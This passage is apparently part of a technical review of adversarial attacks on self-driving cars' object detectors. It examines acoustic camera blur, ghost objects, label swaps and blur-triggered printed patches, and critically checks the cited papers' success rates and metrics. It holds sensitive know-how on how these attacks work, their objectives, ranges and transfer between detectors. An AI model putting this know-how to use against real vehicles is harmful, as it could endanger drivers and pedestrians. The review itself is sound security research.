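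Only the bounds ξ₁ and ξ₂ can exclude impossible motions; the term ‖Δ‖ does little to help. Ji and colleagues describe ‖Δ‖ as the cost of the attack, but it measures how much the pixels change, which is a poor guide to the effort required. A linear blur and a rotational blur can alter a photograph by the same amount, but under the assumed values the linear blur needs an acceleration beyond most sensors' range, while the rotational blur needs only a modest roll.

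The term "black-box" also applies only to the detector. To convert four readings into a blur, the attacker must know the camera's focal length and exposure time, which Ji and colleagues assume the attacker could learn from another camera of the same model. The attacker also needs a clear picture of the scene. The search result is specific to that picture, and as the car drives on, the hydrant looks larger, shifts in the frame and has a different background. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their method focuses on single images and that sustained attacks need further work.

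### A stabiliser that compensates perfectly

All of these formulas assume the ideal stabiliser of the previous section, which reverses any false motion exactly. Ji and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and add that a more realistic model might make the attack more effective, since the simulated blur would be closer to the real one.

The assumption affects the three patterns differently. Many phone stabilisers can only shift a lens element sideways and up or down. This produces straight streaks but can't rotate or magnify the image, so it can't cause rotational or radial blur, whatever the motion readings are. On these cameras, false pitch and yaw readings are the most likely to cause the streaks. Stabilisers that move the image sensor can often rotate it as well, which could allow rotational blur.

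Lens elements can also move only so far. Bouzidi and colleagues limit the false rotation in their simulation to 2 radians a second and the shift to 3% of the image width, which is 58 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide. Under the assumed values, a yaw at their maximum rate would shift the image 67 pixels in one exposure, so the lens would reach its limit before the exposure ended. Bouzidi and colleagues credit these limits to Ji and colleagues, whose paper does not contain the numbers, so they are better treated as reasonable guesses than as measurements.

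Ji and colleagues compared their model with reality in one printed example. It shows a clear street scene, the simulated blur, and a photograph the phone took while exposed to the sound. The two blurred pictures look alike, and in both the detector reports a bench on the pavement where there is none. This is encouraging for the model, but it is a single scene, and the paper gives no measure of how closely simulated and real blurs agree in general.

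Zhu and colleagues avoid the assumption by starting from a real camera. They photograph a scene clearly and again under the sound, then compute the grid of weights, called a point spread function, that best turns the first picture into the second. The grid describes how light from a single point spreads over the surrounding pixels, and its length and direction give the strength and orientation of the blur. Because the camera actually produced this blur, the measurement already includes the effects of lens travel, delays and the link between the two gyroscope axes. However, the attacker can no longer choose the blur, and must find or place something in the scene that this particular blur will cause the detector to get wrong.

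## Ghost objects: detecting something that is not there

Anyone looking at the picture can see the mistake when a detector outlines a person on empty pavement. Counting such mistakes across hundreds of photographs requires a stricter rule, and the attack success rates depend heavily on that rule.

### What counts as a ghost

A blur has created a ghost object if a detection in the blurred picture meets three conditions:

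- Its confidence is above the detector's threshold, so it appears in the output.
- No object of any listed class is in the box.
- The box has little overlap with any box the detector returned for the clear picture.

Published definitions tend to omit one of these conditions. *Deblurring Processor for Motion-Blurred Faces Based on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) counts a detected face as false if its box has an IoU below 0.5 with the hand-drawn boxes. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 48 papers on attacks against self-driving cars, call a false detection a phantom. They define a creating attack as one that makes something falsely recognised as a specific traffic sign, which would exclude a falsely detected person on the pavement. In their simulation, a phantom only has to pass the confidence threshold. They can skip the other conditions because they pasted the pedestrians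 into the street photographs themselves.

Suppose a blur stretches a car's box from 100 pixels wide to 250 without changing its height. The IoU with the old box is 100/250 = 0.4, so the new box would count as a false detection under the 0.5 rule. It is not a ghost, because it contains a car that the detector has outlined badly. If the label has also changed to "bus", the error is a category swap.

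A distant car is harder to classify. It may be only 20 pixels wide, so a blur that splits it into two faint copies can leave neither copy overlapping the car's original position. A "car" detected on one of the copies then meets all three conditions, although all the light in it came from a real car.

The bench that was detected on bare pavement in the road test by Ji and colleagues is a clear example of a ghost object. "Bench" is a category in COCO, the collection of labelled everyday photographs on which most of their detectors had trained. The attack succeeded if the attacker would accept any object, but failed if they wanted a person or a vehicle.

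If a detector labels a tree trunk "person" at 0.6 in the clear picture and at 0.7 in the blurred one, the detection is a ghost that the blur did not create. The overlap condition removes it from the count, but does not remove a trunk that scored 0.38 before the blur and 0.42 after it, if the threshold is 0.4. That trunk counts as new because the detector had not reported it before, even though the blur barely changed its score. Publishing the confidence before and after the blur would distinguish such cases from an empty patch that jumps from nothing to 0.9.

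### The creating score

Ji and colleagues built the overlap condition into the score that steers their search. To create an object, the search tries to make this number as small as possible:

−w₃·S_B·S_C / (U₁ + U₂ + … + U_m) + w₄·‖Δ‖

As in the hiding score, ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change to the picture and S_B·S_C is the score of the label, which here counts only if the label is the class the attacker wants. U₁ to U_m are the IoUs of the new box with each of the m boxes from the clear picture, and w₃ and w₄ are weights. A confident detection lowers the formula's value because of the minus sign. Dividing by the total overlap lowers it further when the new box overlaps little with the old ones.

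The formula divides by zero for the ideal ghost, which overlaps nothing. Ji and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this. Adding a constant to the total overlap would be an obvious fix, but the results then depend heavily on the size of the constant. Compare a faint "person" that scores 0.05 and overlaps nothing with a confident one that scores 0.9 and has a total overlap of 0.1. If the constant is 0.001, the fractions are 0.05/0.001 = 50 and 0.9/0.101 = 8.9, so the search selects the faint detection, which any sensible threshold would remove. If the constant is 1, the fractions are 0.05 and 0.82, so the search selects the confident detection.

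IoU is also low when a small box lies inside a much larger one, even though the small box is completely covered. For example, a "person" box of 40 by 80 pixels that lies entirely within a bus's 400 by 200 box has an IoU with it of only 3,200/80,000 = 0.04. If the detector still reports the bus, it makes more sense to call the extra person a ghost than a swap, although a strict reading of the second condition would rule out calling it a ghost.

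### One empty region, three objects

In the first trials by Ji and colleagues, YOLOv3 detected three different objects in the same empty region of a street photograph, depending on the blur. It detected a person (confidence 0.902) with a slight horizontal blur, a car (0.851) with a heavy horizontal blur, and a boat (0.894) with a heavy slanted blur.

All three detections would pass a threshold of 0.8, so none is borderline. The person and the car came from blur in the same direction, so changing the blur's strength was enough to change the label.

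The researchers varied the filter settings at random within the slight, medium and heavy categories and printed a few results they considered representative. They did not need to search for settings that produced these ghosts. But they did not report how many random blurs they tried, or how many of those produced no ghost in the empty region.

### Ghosts in 400 photographs

For the main simulation, Ji and colleagues randomly selected 200 photographs from each of two collections of driving scenes, BDD100K and KITTI. They ran the search against three versions of YOLO, another academic detector called Faster R-CNN, and the detector from Baidu's Apollo platform. An untargeted attack succeeded if it created an object of any class, a "scenario-targeted" attack if it created an object from any of the six classes that matter for driving, and a targeted attack if it created an object of a single class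 chosen in advance.

These are the success rates on BDD100K, in per cent:

| Detector | Any class | Any of six driving classes | One chosen class (average) | Car | Person | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 16.6 | 57.5 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| YOLOv4 | 93.0 | 88.5 | 34.3 | 83.5 | 42.5 | 2.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 37.7 | 90.5 | 57.5 | 3.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.4 | 95.9 | 37.9 | 88.7 | 65.0 | 3.1 |
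| Apollo | 91.2 | not tested | 40.2 | 79.9 | 47.4 | no such class |

The KITTI results are similar. Success rates ranged from 80.0% to 97.9% for any class, and the average for one chosen class ranged from 19.7% to 46.2%. Ji and colleagues' headline figure of 87.9% for the six driving classes is the average for the four academic detectors over both collections, although they present it as covering all five detectors. They did not run this test on Apollo, which detects almost nothing outside the driving classes.

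Apollo's average for one chosen class, 40.2%, is the highest in the table, but it covers only four classes because Apollo recognises neither stop signs nor traffic lights. Over the same four classes (person, car, truck and bus), the averages are about 21% for YOLOv3, 42% for YOLOv4, 46% for YOLOv5 and 51% for Faster R-CNN, which puts Apollo fourth. Ji and colleagues also caution against comparing Apollo's average with the others, saying that traffic lights and stop signs are harder to create. That is true of stop signs, but on BDD100K traffic lights were easier to create than trucks for all four detectors that recognise both classes, and slightly easier than people for YOLOv3.

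With 200 photographs, every rate should be a multiple of 0.5%, but 97.4% is not. The figures for Faster R-CNN and Apollo on BDD100K fit 194 photographs, so some photographs seem to be missing without explanation. Their absence could change a rate by about three percentage points at most.

The missing success criterion matters far more. Ji and colleagues do not state how much confidence a new box needed to count as a ghost, or how much it could overlap with an old box. If the confidence threshold was low, many of the ghosts counted in the 97.5% rate could be low-confidence detections that a detector with a higher threshold would never report.

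They repeated part of the test with Faster R-CNN on different subsets of BDD100K. The rates differed little between city streets, highways and residential streets, or between clear, cloudy and rainy weather. Shrinking the photographs from 720 lines to 360 also made little difference.

### Why cars appear and stop signs do not

Cars account for most of the successes in the any-class column. Against YOLOv5, the search created a car in 90.5% of the BDD100K photographs, and accepting every other class as well raised the rate by only seven percentage points. A stop sign appeared in six of the 200 photographs (3%) against YOLOv5 and in two against YOLOv3.

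Ji and colleagues say that creating a chosen object is difficult because they only manipulate the pixels around the spot, without adding any object or light to the scene. Their blur formula suggests part of the reason a stop sign is so much harder to create than a car, which this limit doesn't explain by itself. Every blurred pixel is an average of pixels in the clear picture, so it can't be redder than the reddest of them. Without a strongly red object nearby, blurring can't produce the red of a stop sign. A car can be grey, white or black, and most of the street already has those colours.

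Averaging also removes the fine detail that makes a stop sign recognisable. In a straight blur 15 pixels long, each pixel averages 16 points. Two neighbouring pixels along the streak share 15 of those points, so their brightness can differ by at most a sixteenth of the full range. A horizontal blur of that length erases the upright strokes of the lettering and the upright sides of the octagon. A distant car is a rounded mass with a dark underside, and can be recognised with fewer sharp edges.

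However, the search did sometimes create stop signs. On KITTI, it created one in 16.5% of the photographs against Faster R-CNN, compared with 5.5% or less against the YOLO versions. Ji and colleagues do not explain this exception.

How often each class appears in the training data may also contribute to the order, but can't account for it alone. COCO contains roughly twenty times as many cars as stop signs, which may make a detector more likely to report a car when the evidence is vague. But COCO also contains several times as many people as cars, and on BDD100K ghost people were harder to create than ghost cars for every detector.

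Some of the created cars may also have been real cars that the detector missed in the clear photograph and found only after the blur. In the clear BDD100K photographs, YOLOv3 reported 741 objects of the driving classes and YOLOv5 reported 1,708. YOLOv3 more likely missed many real objects than YOLOv5 invented many, because YOLOv3 has trouble with small objects. Streets contain many more distant cars than distant stop signs, so counting missed objects as created would inflate the rate for cars in particular. This probably isn't the main cause of the high rates, since YOLOv3 missed the most objects and had the lowest rate. Checking each new box against the photograph would settle the question, but Ji and colleagues describe no such check.

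### What random blur would do

Ji and colleagues do not report how often a random blur of the same strength creates a ghost. That rate would help show how much the search contributed.

The comparison has to be fair to random blur, because the search gets many attempts at each photograph. If a single random blur creates a ghost with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

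1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and n = 50, this comes to 92%, close to the rate for YOLOv4. An attacker who tries 50 blurs and keeps the best could therefore appear to have a 92% success rate even if ordinary blur works only 5% of the time. The real rate would be lower because similar blurs tend to give similar results, so the attempts are not independent. The paper does not state the number of attempts per photograph either. A proper control would test random blur on the same photographs, with the same limits on strength and the same number of attempts, and report the success rate for both a single blur and the best one.

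Research on ordinary blur suggests that it rarely causes detectors to report objects that are not there, at least at high thresholds. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) describes detection failure as increasing with blur severity. *SHOP* (2022), on finding small handheld objects in blurry video, attributes one of its results to YOLOv5 missing far more objects than it falsely detects when the threshold is high. Neither paper measured how often blur causes a detector to report an object in an empty region of a street.

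Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues came closer to testing unsearched blur. They used sound to shake a camera while it filmed 100 COCO photographs on a monitor, without selecting the blur to suit each photograph. They saw false detections but didn't publish a rate for them, reporting only the fall in confidence and in the share of confident detections.

The simulation shows that most street photographs have a blur that produces a ghost, at least within the researchers' unstated limits on blur strength. It does not show that these blurs are so rare that only a search can find them. The search probably matters more for an attacker who wants a particular object, because a random blur isn't chosen to produce a bus rather than a car. Drivers would be at greater risk if random blur often produced ghosts, since potholes would then cause them without any attacker.

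### Ghosts made of added light

An attacker can also put an object into a picture by shining light into the lens. *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) does this with lens flare. When a bright light reaches a camera, part of it bounces between the glass surfaces of the lens and lands on the image sensor as pale polygons, which photographers also call ghosts. With an ordinary lamp, each polygon has a single colour, but when Man and colleagues used a projector instead, the projected picture appeared inside the polygon. In their opening example, YOLOv3 detects a projected stop sign.

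The camera's automatic exposure makes the effect stronger. As the projector adds light, the camera reduces its exposure, and the real scene darkens to the fraction

γ = I_env / (I + I_env)

of its former brightness, where I_env is the surrounding light and I is the projector's light at the camera. If the two are equal, the scene drops to half its brightness. The flare becomes darker too, but it gains more from the added light than it loses, so it stands out against the scene.

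Blur only moves light around, while a projector adds it. Blur turned the earlier strip of pixels, 0 0 0 9 9 9 0 0 0, into 0 0 0 3 6 9 6 3 0, and both strips add up to 27. A projector can turn the same strip into 0 5 0 9 9 9 0 0 0, which adds up to 32. Apart from the general darkening, it can raise a pixel but not lower it, and Man and colleagues had to build this restriction into their search for effective patterns. A projector also adds its own colours and shapes, so a stop sign, the hardest ghost to make by blurring, is a natural choice for projection. Zhu and colleagues combined the two approaches by designing printed patches that add suitable material to the scene, which the blur then turns into an object.

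The success rates of the two methods are not comparable. Man and colleagues mostly tested a classifier, which assigns one label to a whole picture. They cropped the flare from the image and passed it to a model that chose among eight traffic signs, so no detector had to find the ghost first. When they simply projected a reduced picture of a sign, the model chose the intended sign in 41% of attempts at 1 metre, 34% at 3 metres and 10% at 5 metres. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, so the result at 5 metres is no better than chance. At that distance, the flare contained only 2 by 2 projected pixels.

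Using the classifier's internals to calculate a pattern for each sign worked better. In simulation these patterns succeeded every time at all five distances, and with the real camera the success rate fell only a little as the distance grew. On a second camera with a simpler lens, the success rate was 75% at 1 metre and 12.5% at 4 metres, which is again the level of chance.

Daylight hinders projection but slightly helps blur. In outdoor tests, Man and colleagues used a projector to try to change the label of a real sign. They succeeded in 51% of attempts at dusk, 42.9% at night and none at noon, when sunlight overwhelmed the projector. In the simulation by Ji and colleagues, creating an object by blur worked slightly less well at night, which they attribute to the many dark pixels in night photographs averaging out to a uniform dark tone. They report 103 daytime, 64 dawn and 33 night photographs,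 the same numbers as for clear, cloudy and rainy weather. This looks like a copying error, so the size of the night group is uncertain.

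## Patches that turn into an object only when the image blurs

Blur alone seldom produces the object an attacker wants, because it can only mix light already in the scene. Zhu and colleagues, who first presented their work at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2023, chose a blur that sound can produce in a real camera and computed a printed picture to go with it. The print, which they call TPatch, should have no effect in a sharp image. Under the chosen blur, it should make the detector report a stop sign where the print hangs, or miss a real sign that the print is stuck to.

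An ordinary adversarial patch is a sticker or poster with a pattern computed to make a model err. It affects every car whose camera captures it, so a car with patch-detection software may find it before the intended victim does. A triggered patch should affect only the car whose camera the attacker disturbs.

Like backdoor attacks, TPatch uses a trigger, but it leaves the model unchanged. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a backdoor as a hidden association inside the model.

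A strip of pixels shows how one print can look different to a detector in a sharp and a blurred image. It crosses three thin bright stripes:

0 0 9 0 0 9 0 0 9 0 0 0 0

The same three-pixel sweep as in the earlier strips turns it into

0 0 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 0 0

The blur has merged the stripes into a solid grey bar. A blur along the stripes would have left them separate, so the effect depends on the blur's direction as well as its strength. A print can also supply the red needed for a stop sign.

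### Training with two opposed aims

To create the pattern, Zhu and colleagues placed a patch in many photographs, ran the detector on sharp and blurred versions, and adjusted the patch's pixels step by step to improve the results. A colour patch of 48 by 48 pixels has 6,912 adjustable values, compared with four in the blur search by Ji and colleagues. Zhu's team used the detector's internal parameters to work out which way to adjust so many values.

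Training a patch to produce a ghost stop sign raises its "stop sign" score in the blurred image and lowers it in the sharp one. Training an ordinary patch does only the first. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the score for the blurred image, and the negative logarithm of one minus the score for the sharp image. A patch that scores 0.9 when blurred and 0.05 when sharp incurs penalties of 0.11 and 0.05. An ordinary patch that scores 0.9 in both cases incurs 0.11 and 2.30, so the ghost training would change its pattern to look less like a stop sign when sharp.

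To hide a real sign, the attacker reverses the aims and tries to keep the sign's score high in the sharp image but make it drop sharply in the blurred one.

Two further terms affect the patch's appearance. One penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, which makes the pattern smoother and helps it survive printing and photography. The other makes the patch resemble a chosen picture, such as a cartoon character. It compares features that a separate image-recognition network extracts from each image, so the patch can keep the picture's outlines while its colours and textures vary. Zhu and colleagues concede that an alert person may still notice the patch.

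To make the patch robust, they randomly changed its size, angle and colours during training. They also trained it on several blurs close to the intended one, because sound never produces exactly the same blur twice, and on several others that should leave it inactive.

### A chosen object in nine photographs out of ten

In simulation, Zhu and colleagues tested the patches against YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on 2,000 street photographs that they had not used in training. An attempt counted as a success only if the error appeared with the blur and not without it. The detector's box also had to match the patch, or the object carrying it, with an IoU of at least 0.5.

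On average across the three detectors, the patches created the chosen object in 91.9% of attempts and hid a real one in 88.4%. Cars were the easiest objects to create, as they were with blur alone, and people were the hardest to hide.

This is far above the few per cent that blur alone achieved for stop signs, but the printed patch is not the only difference between the attacks. Ji and colleagues saw only the detector's output and had to find a new blur for every photograph. A TPatch works in scenes it was not trained on, but the attacker needs access to a detector's internals to make one.

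The success rate stayed above 88% when Zhu and colleagues chose other blur directions and strengths as the trigger. An attacker can therefore use whatever blur the camera readily produces, which is useful because the gyroscope's linked axes limit the choice of blur.

Patch size mattered more. Very small patches almost never worked, and the success rate against YOLOv5 jumped when the patch reached 32 pixels across and again at 64. At the focal length of 1,000 pixels assumed earlier, a board 60 centimetres wide is 32 pixels across at about 19 metres and 64 pixels across at about 9 metres.

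### What "maximum" means in the road tests

For the outdoor tests, Zhu and colleagues mounted a phone on the front of a small self-driving test vehicle. They drove it along closed roads at 5 kilometres an hour, starting about 15 metres from the print and stopping 1 or 2 metres away. In the main test, the sound source was right beside the phone. Each approach lasted about ten seconds, or 300 frames.

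They report maximum success rates of 100% for hiding objects and 86.4% for creating them, counting successes in the best run of 150 consecutive frames in each clip. The 86.4% is an average over three detectors, whose best runs reached 64.0%, 95.3% and 100%.

For a clip of exactly 300 frames, the success rate over the best 150-frame run limits the rate over the whole approach. The overall rate could be as low as half the best-run rate, if the other 150 frames contain no successes. It cannot exceed the best-run rate, because neither half of the clip can have a higher rate than the best run. An average best-run rate of 86.4% is therefore compatible with an overall rate anywhere between 43.2% and 86.4%.

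Faster R-CNN had the lowest of the three results, with a success rate of 100% in the best 50 frames, 90% in the best 100 and 64% in the best 150. That is 90 successful frames out of 100 but only 96 out of 150, so nearly all the successes in the longer run could have fallen within about three seconds.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the same videos through detectors for which they had not trained the patch. This table gives the creating rates, in per cent, for the best 150 frames:

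| Patch trained for | Tested on Faster R-CNN | Tested on YOLOv3 | Tested on YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 64.0 | 46.7 | 20.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 92.7 | 100.0 | 77.3 |
| YOLOv5 | 71.3 | 77.3 | 95.3 |

When patches are tested on detectors they weren't made for, the average is 64.2%, ranging from 20.0% to 92.7%. The patch made for YOLOv3 worked better against Faster R-CNN than the patch made for Faster R-CNN. Each row comes from a single patch, so differences between patches or drives may affect the results as much as the choice of detector.

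In the simulation, patches transferred well only between similar models. The average success rate for hiding and creating objects was 86% between the two YOLO versions but 49% between YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which has a different design.

A second group, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), found much weaker transfer on the road. *L-HAWK* tested a similar patch triggered by a coloured laser stripe across the image instead of by blur. On unfamiliar detectors, its object-creating patches averaged about 27% success in the best 50 frames, compared with 85.3% for TPatch. Five of the six combinations reached 26% or less, and two of those never worked. The trigger and camera were different, so this doesn't contradict the TPatch result, but it is a reason not to treat 64.2% as typical of triggered patches.

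Hiding transferred far better, at 98.3% on average for TPatch. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a sticker on a stop sign already damages the features that any detector relies on, which makes the blur more effective. They also tested the sign without a sticker under similar sound, and the detector missed it in only 3.3% of the best 150 frames. Blur alone therefore explains little of the result. Testing a plain sticker under the same blur would show how much of the rest comes from the trained pattern.

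### How inactive is an inactive patch?

Bad roads and low light at night can also blur a car's camera images, which could trigger a patch without an attacker causing the blur. In simulation, Zhu and colleagues found an average accidental triggering rate of 1% across 15 blurs that differed from the intended ones in strength or direction. Thirteen of these never triggered the patch. The other two, which had half the intended strength and a similar direction, triggered it 5% and 10% of the time. The average would be higher if it included more blurs like these two.

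Forward motion produces radial blur, which is less like the blur that triggers the patch. With the blur measured at 40 to 60 kilometres an hour in dim light, none of 500 simulated images triggered the patch. The rate rose to 5.2% with blur that the paper associates with 200 to 300 kilometres an hour.

On the road, hiding patches were triggered by accident in an average of 0.6% of frames across different speeds and 0.2% across different road surfaces. For creating patches, the averages were 1.1% and 2.2%. These figures also come from the 150 consecutive frames with the most errors, of which 2.2% is about three frames, so they overstate the rate for a whole drive. But the vehicle never exceeded 15 kilometres an hour, and a board beside a real road would be in view of every passing car. Ordinary noise is a smaller concern, since loud music, road noise and car horns played next to the phone affected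 neither its images nor its motion readings.

A dormant patch is also harder to detect with software that searches for adversarial patches. Many such methods look for a small area with an unusually strong influence on the model's output, and a dormant patch has little. Zhu and colleagues found that two of these methods marked less of a dormant TPatch than of a random pattern. Liu and colleagues tested three detection methods on their own laser-triggered patch, which recognised 2.5% to 4.7% of dormant patches and 99% to 100% of active ones. Searching for patches before they are activated would therefore find few of them, although the car under attack could still detect one while it is active.

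### Label changes without a detector

Zhu and colleagues also report an 85.7% success rate for altering, but they tested this only on image classifiers, which don't draw boxes around objects. Across eight classifiers, the rates ranged from 73.8% for MobileNet to more than 95% for the VGG models. Success varied even more with the choice of label. Against the classifier Inception v3, patches for "traffic light" succeeded more than 99% of the time, while those for "trolleybus" succeeded 0.04% of the time.

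In an indoor test, a patch sat next to a computer mouse. With the sound off, three classifiers labelled the picture "mouse". With the sound on, the top label became "traffic light" in all of the best 150 frames.

This does not demonstrate a category swap. The mouse may have remained as recognisable as before, and the patch may only have produced a stronger response. A detector given the same picture could report both the mouse and a ghost traffic light beside it.

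Liu and colleagues did test label changes on detectors, and 96.9% succeeded in simulation. But no real object changed its label, because they used a free-standing print that the detector had to report as one class without the laser and as another with it. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, came closer to a real swap by using coloured light to activate patches on traffic signs. In digital images, they changed a sign's label in 75.4% to 91.8% of attempts, depending on the detector. These results suggest that a blur-triggered patch might change a real object's label too, but neither study tested this.

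### What the attacker must add

A TPatch attack requires a board or sticker on the victim's route that is in the camera's view, and large enough in the image, while the sound is on. People can find, photograph or remove the patch, whereas an attack that uses only sound leaves no object in the street.

The attacker must also know more, because training requires the internals of the victim's detector or of a similar model. The black-box results show that a similar model can be an unreliable substitute. Zhu and colleagues also assume that the attacker can obtain the same model of camera as the victim's to measure the blur.

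The sound source also has to be close. With a source at the roadside, attempts to create an object succeeded in 98% of the best 50 frames at 5 metres, 74% at 6 metres and 48% at 7 metres. Attempts to hide an object still reached 100% at 6 metres and fell to 70% at 7 metres. A passing car's movement changes the pitch that reaches the camera, so the attacker must know the car's speed and adjust for it. The experimenters avoided this problem by keeping the speed constant.

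Liu and colleagues present their laser as a solution to TPatch's short range, comparing its 91.9% success rate at 50 metres with TPatch's 59% at 7 metres. The 59% averages the success rates for hiding and creating objects at the greatest distance Zhu and colleagues tested, where the effect was already fading. At 5 metres the same average is 99%. The laser reaches much further, but the attacker must keep it aimed at the camera of a moving car.

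Jiang and colleagues trigger their patches with coloured light on the print or a nearby object such as a traffic cone, without interfering with the camera, so the attacker doesn't need to know which camera the car uses. However, every passing car's camera can pick up the cone, so the attack loses much of the selectivity that sound provides. They also found that adding goals makes a patch harder to train. Patches meant to be harmless without a cone and hide a sign with one met both conditions in 70% to 88% of attempts. When the patch had to cause one error without the cone and a different one with it, the rate fell to between 42% and 55%.

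## Category swaps: a real object under the wrong label

Ji and colleagues searched for simulated blurs that would make the detector YOLOv5 give the wrong label to cars, people and traffic lights in BDD100K street photographs. The search succeeded for 99.6% of these objects when any wrong label counted. When it had to produce one particular wrong label, the average success rate was 34.1%.

### When a wrong label counts as a swap

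In a category swap, the detector labels a real object correctly in the clear picture, but in the blurred picture it reports a different class in the same place instead of the correct one.

*TIDE* (2020), a toolbox that sorts detectors' mistakes into types, uses overlap thresholds that can define "the same place". *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji, 2026) lists them. A box with the wrong class is a classification error if its IoU with a real object's box is at least 0.5. A box whose IoU is below 0.1 with every real object is a background error, which corresponds to a ghost object. A wrong-class box between these thresholds counts as wrong in both class and location.

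Suppose the detector misses the hydrant, whose box is 40 pixels wide and 80 high, and instead reports a "person" of the same size 35 pixels to the right. The two boxes overlap in a strip 5 pixels wide, so their IoU is 400/6,000 = 0.07, and the blur counts as having hidden one object and created another. If the person's box is only 10 pixels to the right, the IoU is 0.6 and the error counts as a swap.

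The middle range is harder to interpret, because a person is taller than a hydrant and a "person" box drawn around a hydrant can be too tall to match it well. A box 50 pixels wide and 140 high that contains the whole hydrant has an IoU of 3,200/7,000 = 0.46, so it misses the threshold even though the hydrant's shape plainly led to the detection. A hydrant-sized box shifted by 30 pixels mostly covers bare pavement, but its IoU of 0.14 puts it in the same range. *TIDE* criticises an older method of error analysis for counting all such boxes as misclassified. Listing them separately would be better.

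A false box that overlaps a real object is also not a category swap if the correct label remains in the output. Many detectors remove duplicate boxes separately for each class, so they can keep both a "hydrant" box and a "person" box at the same spot. The vehicle then still detects the hydrant, along with a ghost person.

Other statistics can hide a swap. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a paper on why detectors miss objects, can count a mislabelled object as a missed one, so a swap may appear in a table of misses. Armory's *Object Detection Poisoning*, which documents a library for evaluating attacks, counts an object as having disappeared only if no predicted box overlaps it enough, so a swapped hydrant does not count as having disappeared.

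A faint blur can be enough to change a label when the detector's top two scores are close. Vans and pick-up trucks lie near the border between "car" and "truck", so a detector may score one at 0.48 for truck and 0.45 for car in the clear picture. If a faint blur changes these scores to 0.45 for truck and 0.46 for car, the label changes to "car". If the vehicle was a van that the detector had wrongly called a truck, the new label may even be more accurate. As with ghosts, comparing the scores before and after the blur would show how much the blur contributed.

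### How the altering score works

To alter an object, Ji and colleagues' search tries to make this number as small as possible:

−w₅·U·S_B·S_C + w₆·‖Δ‖

U is the IoU of the new box with the object's old one, w₅ and w₆ are weights, and the other symbols mean the same as in the creating score. The search therefore looks for a large product of the overlap and the detector's confidence in the wrong label.

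The table shows invented scores for the hydrant when the attacker wants the detector to label it "person". The last column is the product that the search tries to raise, without the penalty for heavy blur.

| Picture | Overlap U | Box confidence | Hydrant probability | Person probability | Person's score | U × person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
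| Slight blur | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Medium blur | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Heavy blur | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the slight blur leaves the hydrant in the output with a score of 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. The medium blur produces a swap, since "person" scores 0.46 and "hydrant" only 0.18. The heavy blur produces the most confident "person" detection, but mostly beside the hydrant, so its product is lower and the search would choose the medium blur.

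Multiplying the two quantities lets high confidence make up for poor overlap. A "person" with a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.4 has a product of 0.36, which is higher than the medium blur's 0.34 even though its overlap is below *TIDE*'s threshold for a classification error. The formula also doesn't penalise cases where the correct label survives. Both gaps matter because, as with ghosts, the paper states no strict test for which attempts succeeded. The paper's altering rates may therefore include some ghosts.

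### The hydrant in both directions

The two hydrant examples from Ji and colleagues illustrate opposite dangers. If the detector labels a person as a hydrant, the vehicle fails to recognize a pedestrian, and if it labels a hydrant as a person, the vehicle may stop for no reason. Their image of the first case is a KITTI photograph with simulated blur.

Neither direction has its own success rate. Hydrants are not among the six driving classes, so a hydrant mislabelled as a person is counted in a grouped result that covers any object outside the six classes mislabelled as one of them. YOLOv3 made this error for 75% of such objects on BDD100K, and the rate was between 97.3% and 100% in the other seven combinations of detector and photo collection. A hydrant labelled "car" also counts as a success, so the rate for "person" alone could be much lower.

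The paper does not give the number of objects behind these percentages, but each percentage implies a minimum. A rate of 75% needs at least four objects, three of which changed. YOLOv4's 97.3% on KITTI needs at least 37, because no fraction with a smaller denominator than 36/37 rounds to 97.3%. YOLOv5's 99.6% needs at least 223. A rate of 100% could come from a single object.

YOLOv3's 75% rate for turning outside objects into driving objects probably comes from very few objects. On BDD100K, the paper reports 82.1% for driving objects that turned into something outside the six classes, and 82.2% for both directions combined. The combined rate should lie between 75% and 82.1%, so at least one figure is wrong. If the table reversed 82.1 and 82.2, and the search attacked all 741 driving objects that YOLOv3 had detected, the figures would be consistent with 4, 8 or 12 outside objects. If there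 were only four, one more failure would have lowered the rate from 75% to 50%.

### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

These are the simulated success rates for altering, in per cent, with BDD100K first and KITTI second:

| Detector | Driving object to any other class | Into or out of the six driving classes | One chosen pair (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.8 / 98.7 | 82.2 / 96.9 | 23.7 / 19.8 |
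| YOLOv4 | 98.1 / 97.2 | 97.9 / 95.6 | 32.3 / 28.3 |
| YOLOv5 | 99.6 / 99.3 | 98.2 / 97.1 | 34.1 / 32.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.0 / 99.4 | 95.5 / 97.2 | 20.5 / 30.6 |
| Apollo | 67.0 / 73.1 | not tested | 16.6 / 18.3 |

A chosen pair is a swap from one driving class to another, such as bus to truck. The gap between the any-class and chosen-pair columns arises partly because more wrong labels count as a success in the any-class column. The four academic detectors use the 80 classes of COCO, so a car has 79 possible wrong labels, and any one of them is enough. Apollo has few classes beyond person, car, truck and bus, which probably explains why its any-class rate is the lowest. That low rate is not evidence that Apollo recognises blurred objects better.

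For most of the academic detectors, changing an object's label to one outside the driving classes was nearly as easy as changing it to any wrong label. Of the 79 wrong labels a car can receive, 74 are outside the driving classes, and any of them, such as bottle or bird, would serve an attacker who wants the vehicle to ignore the car.

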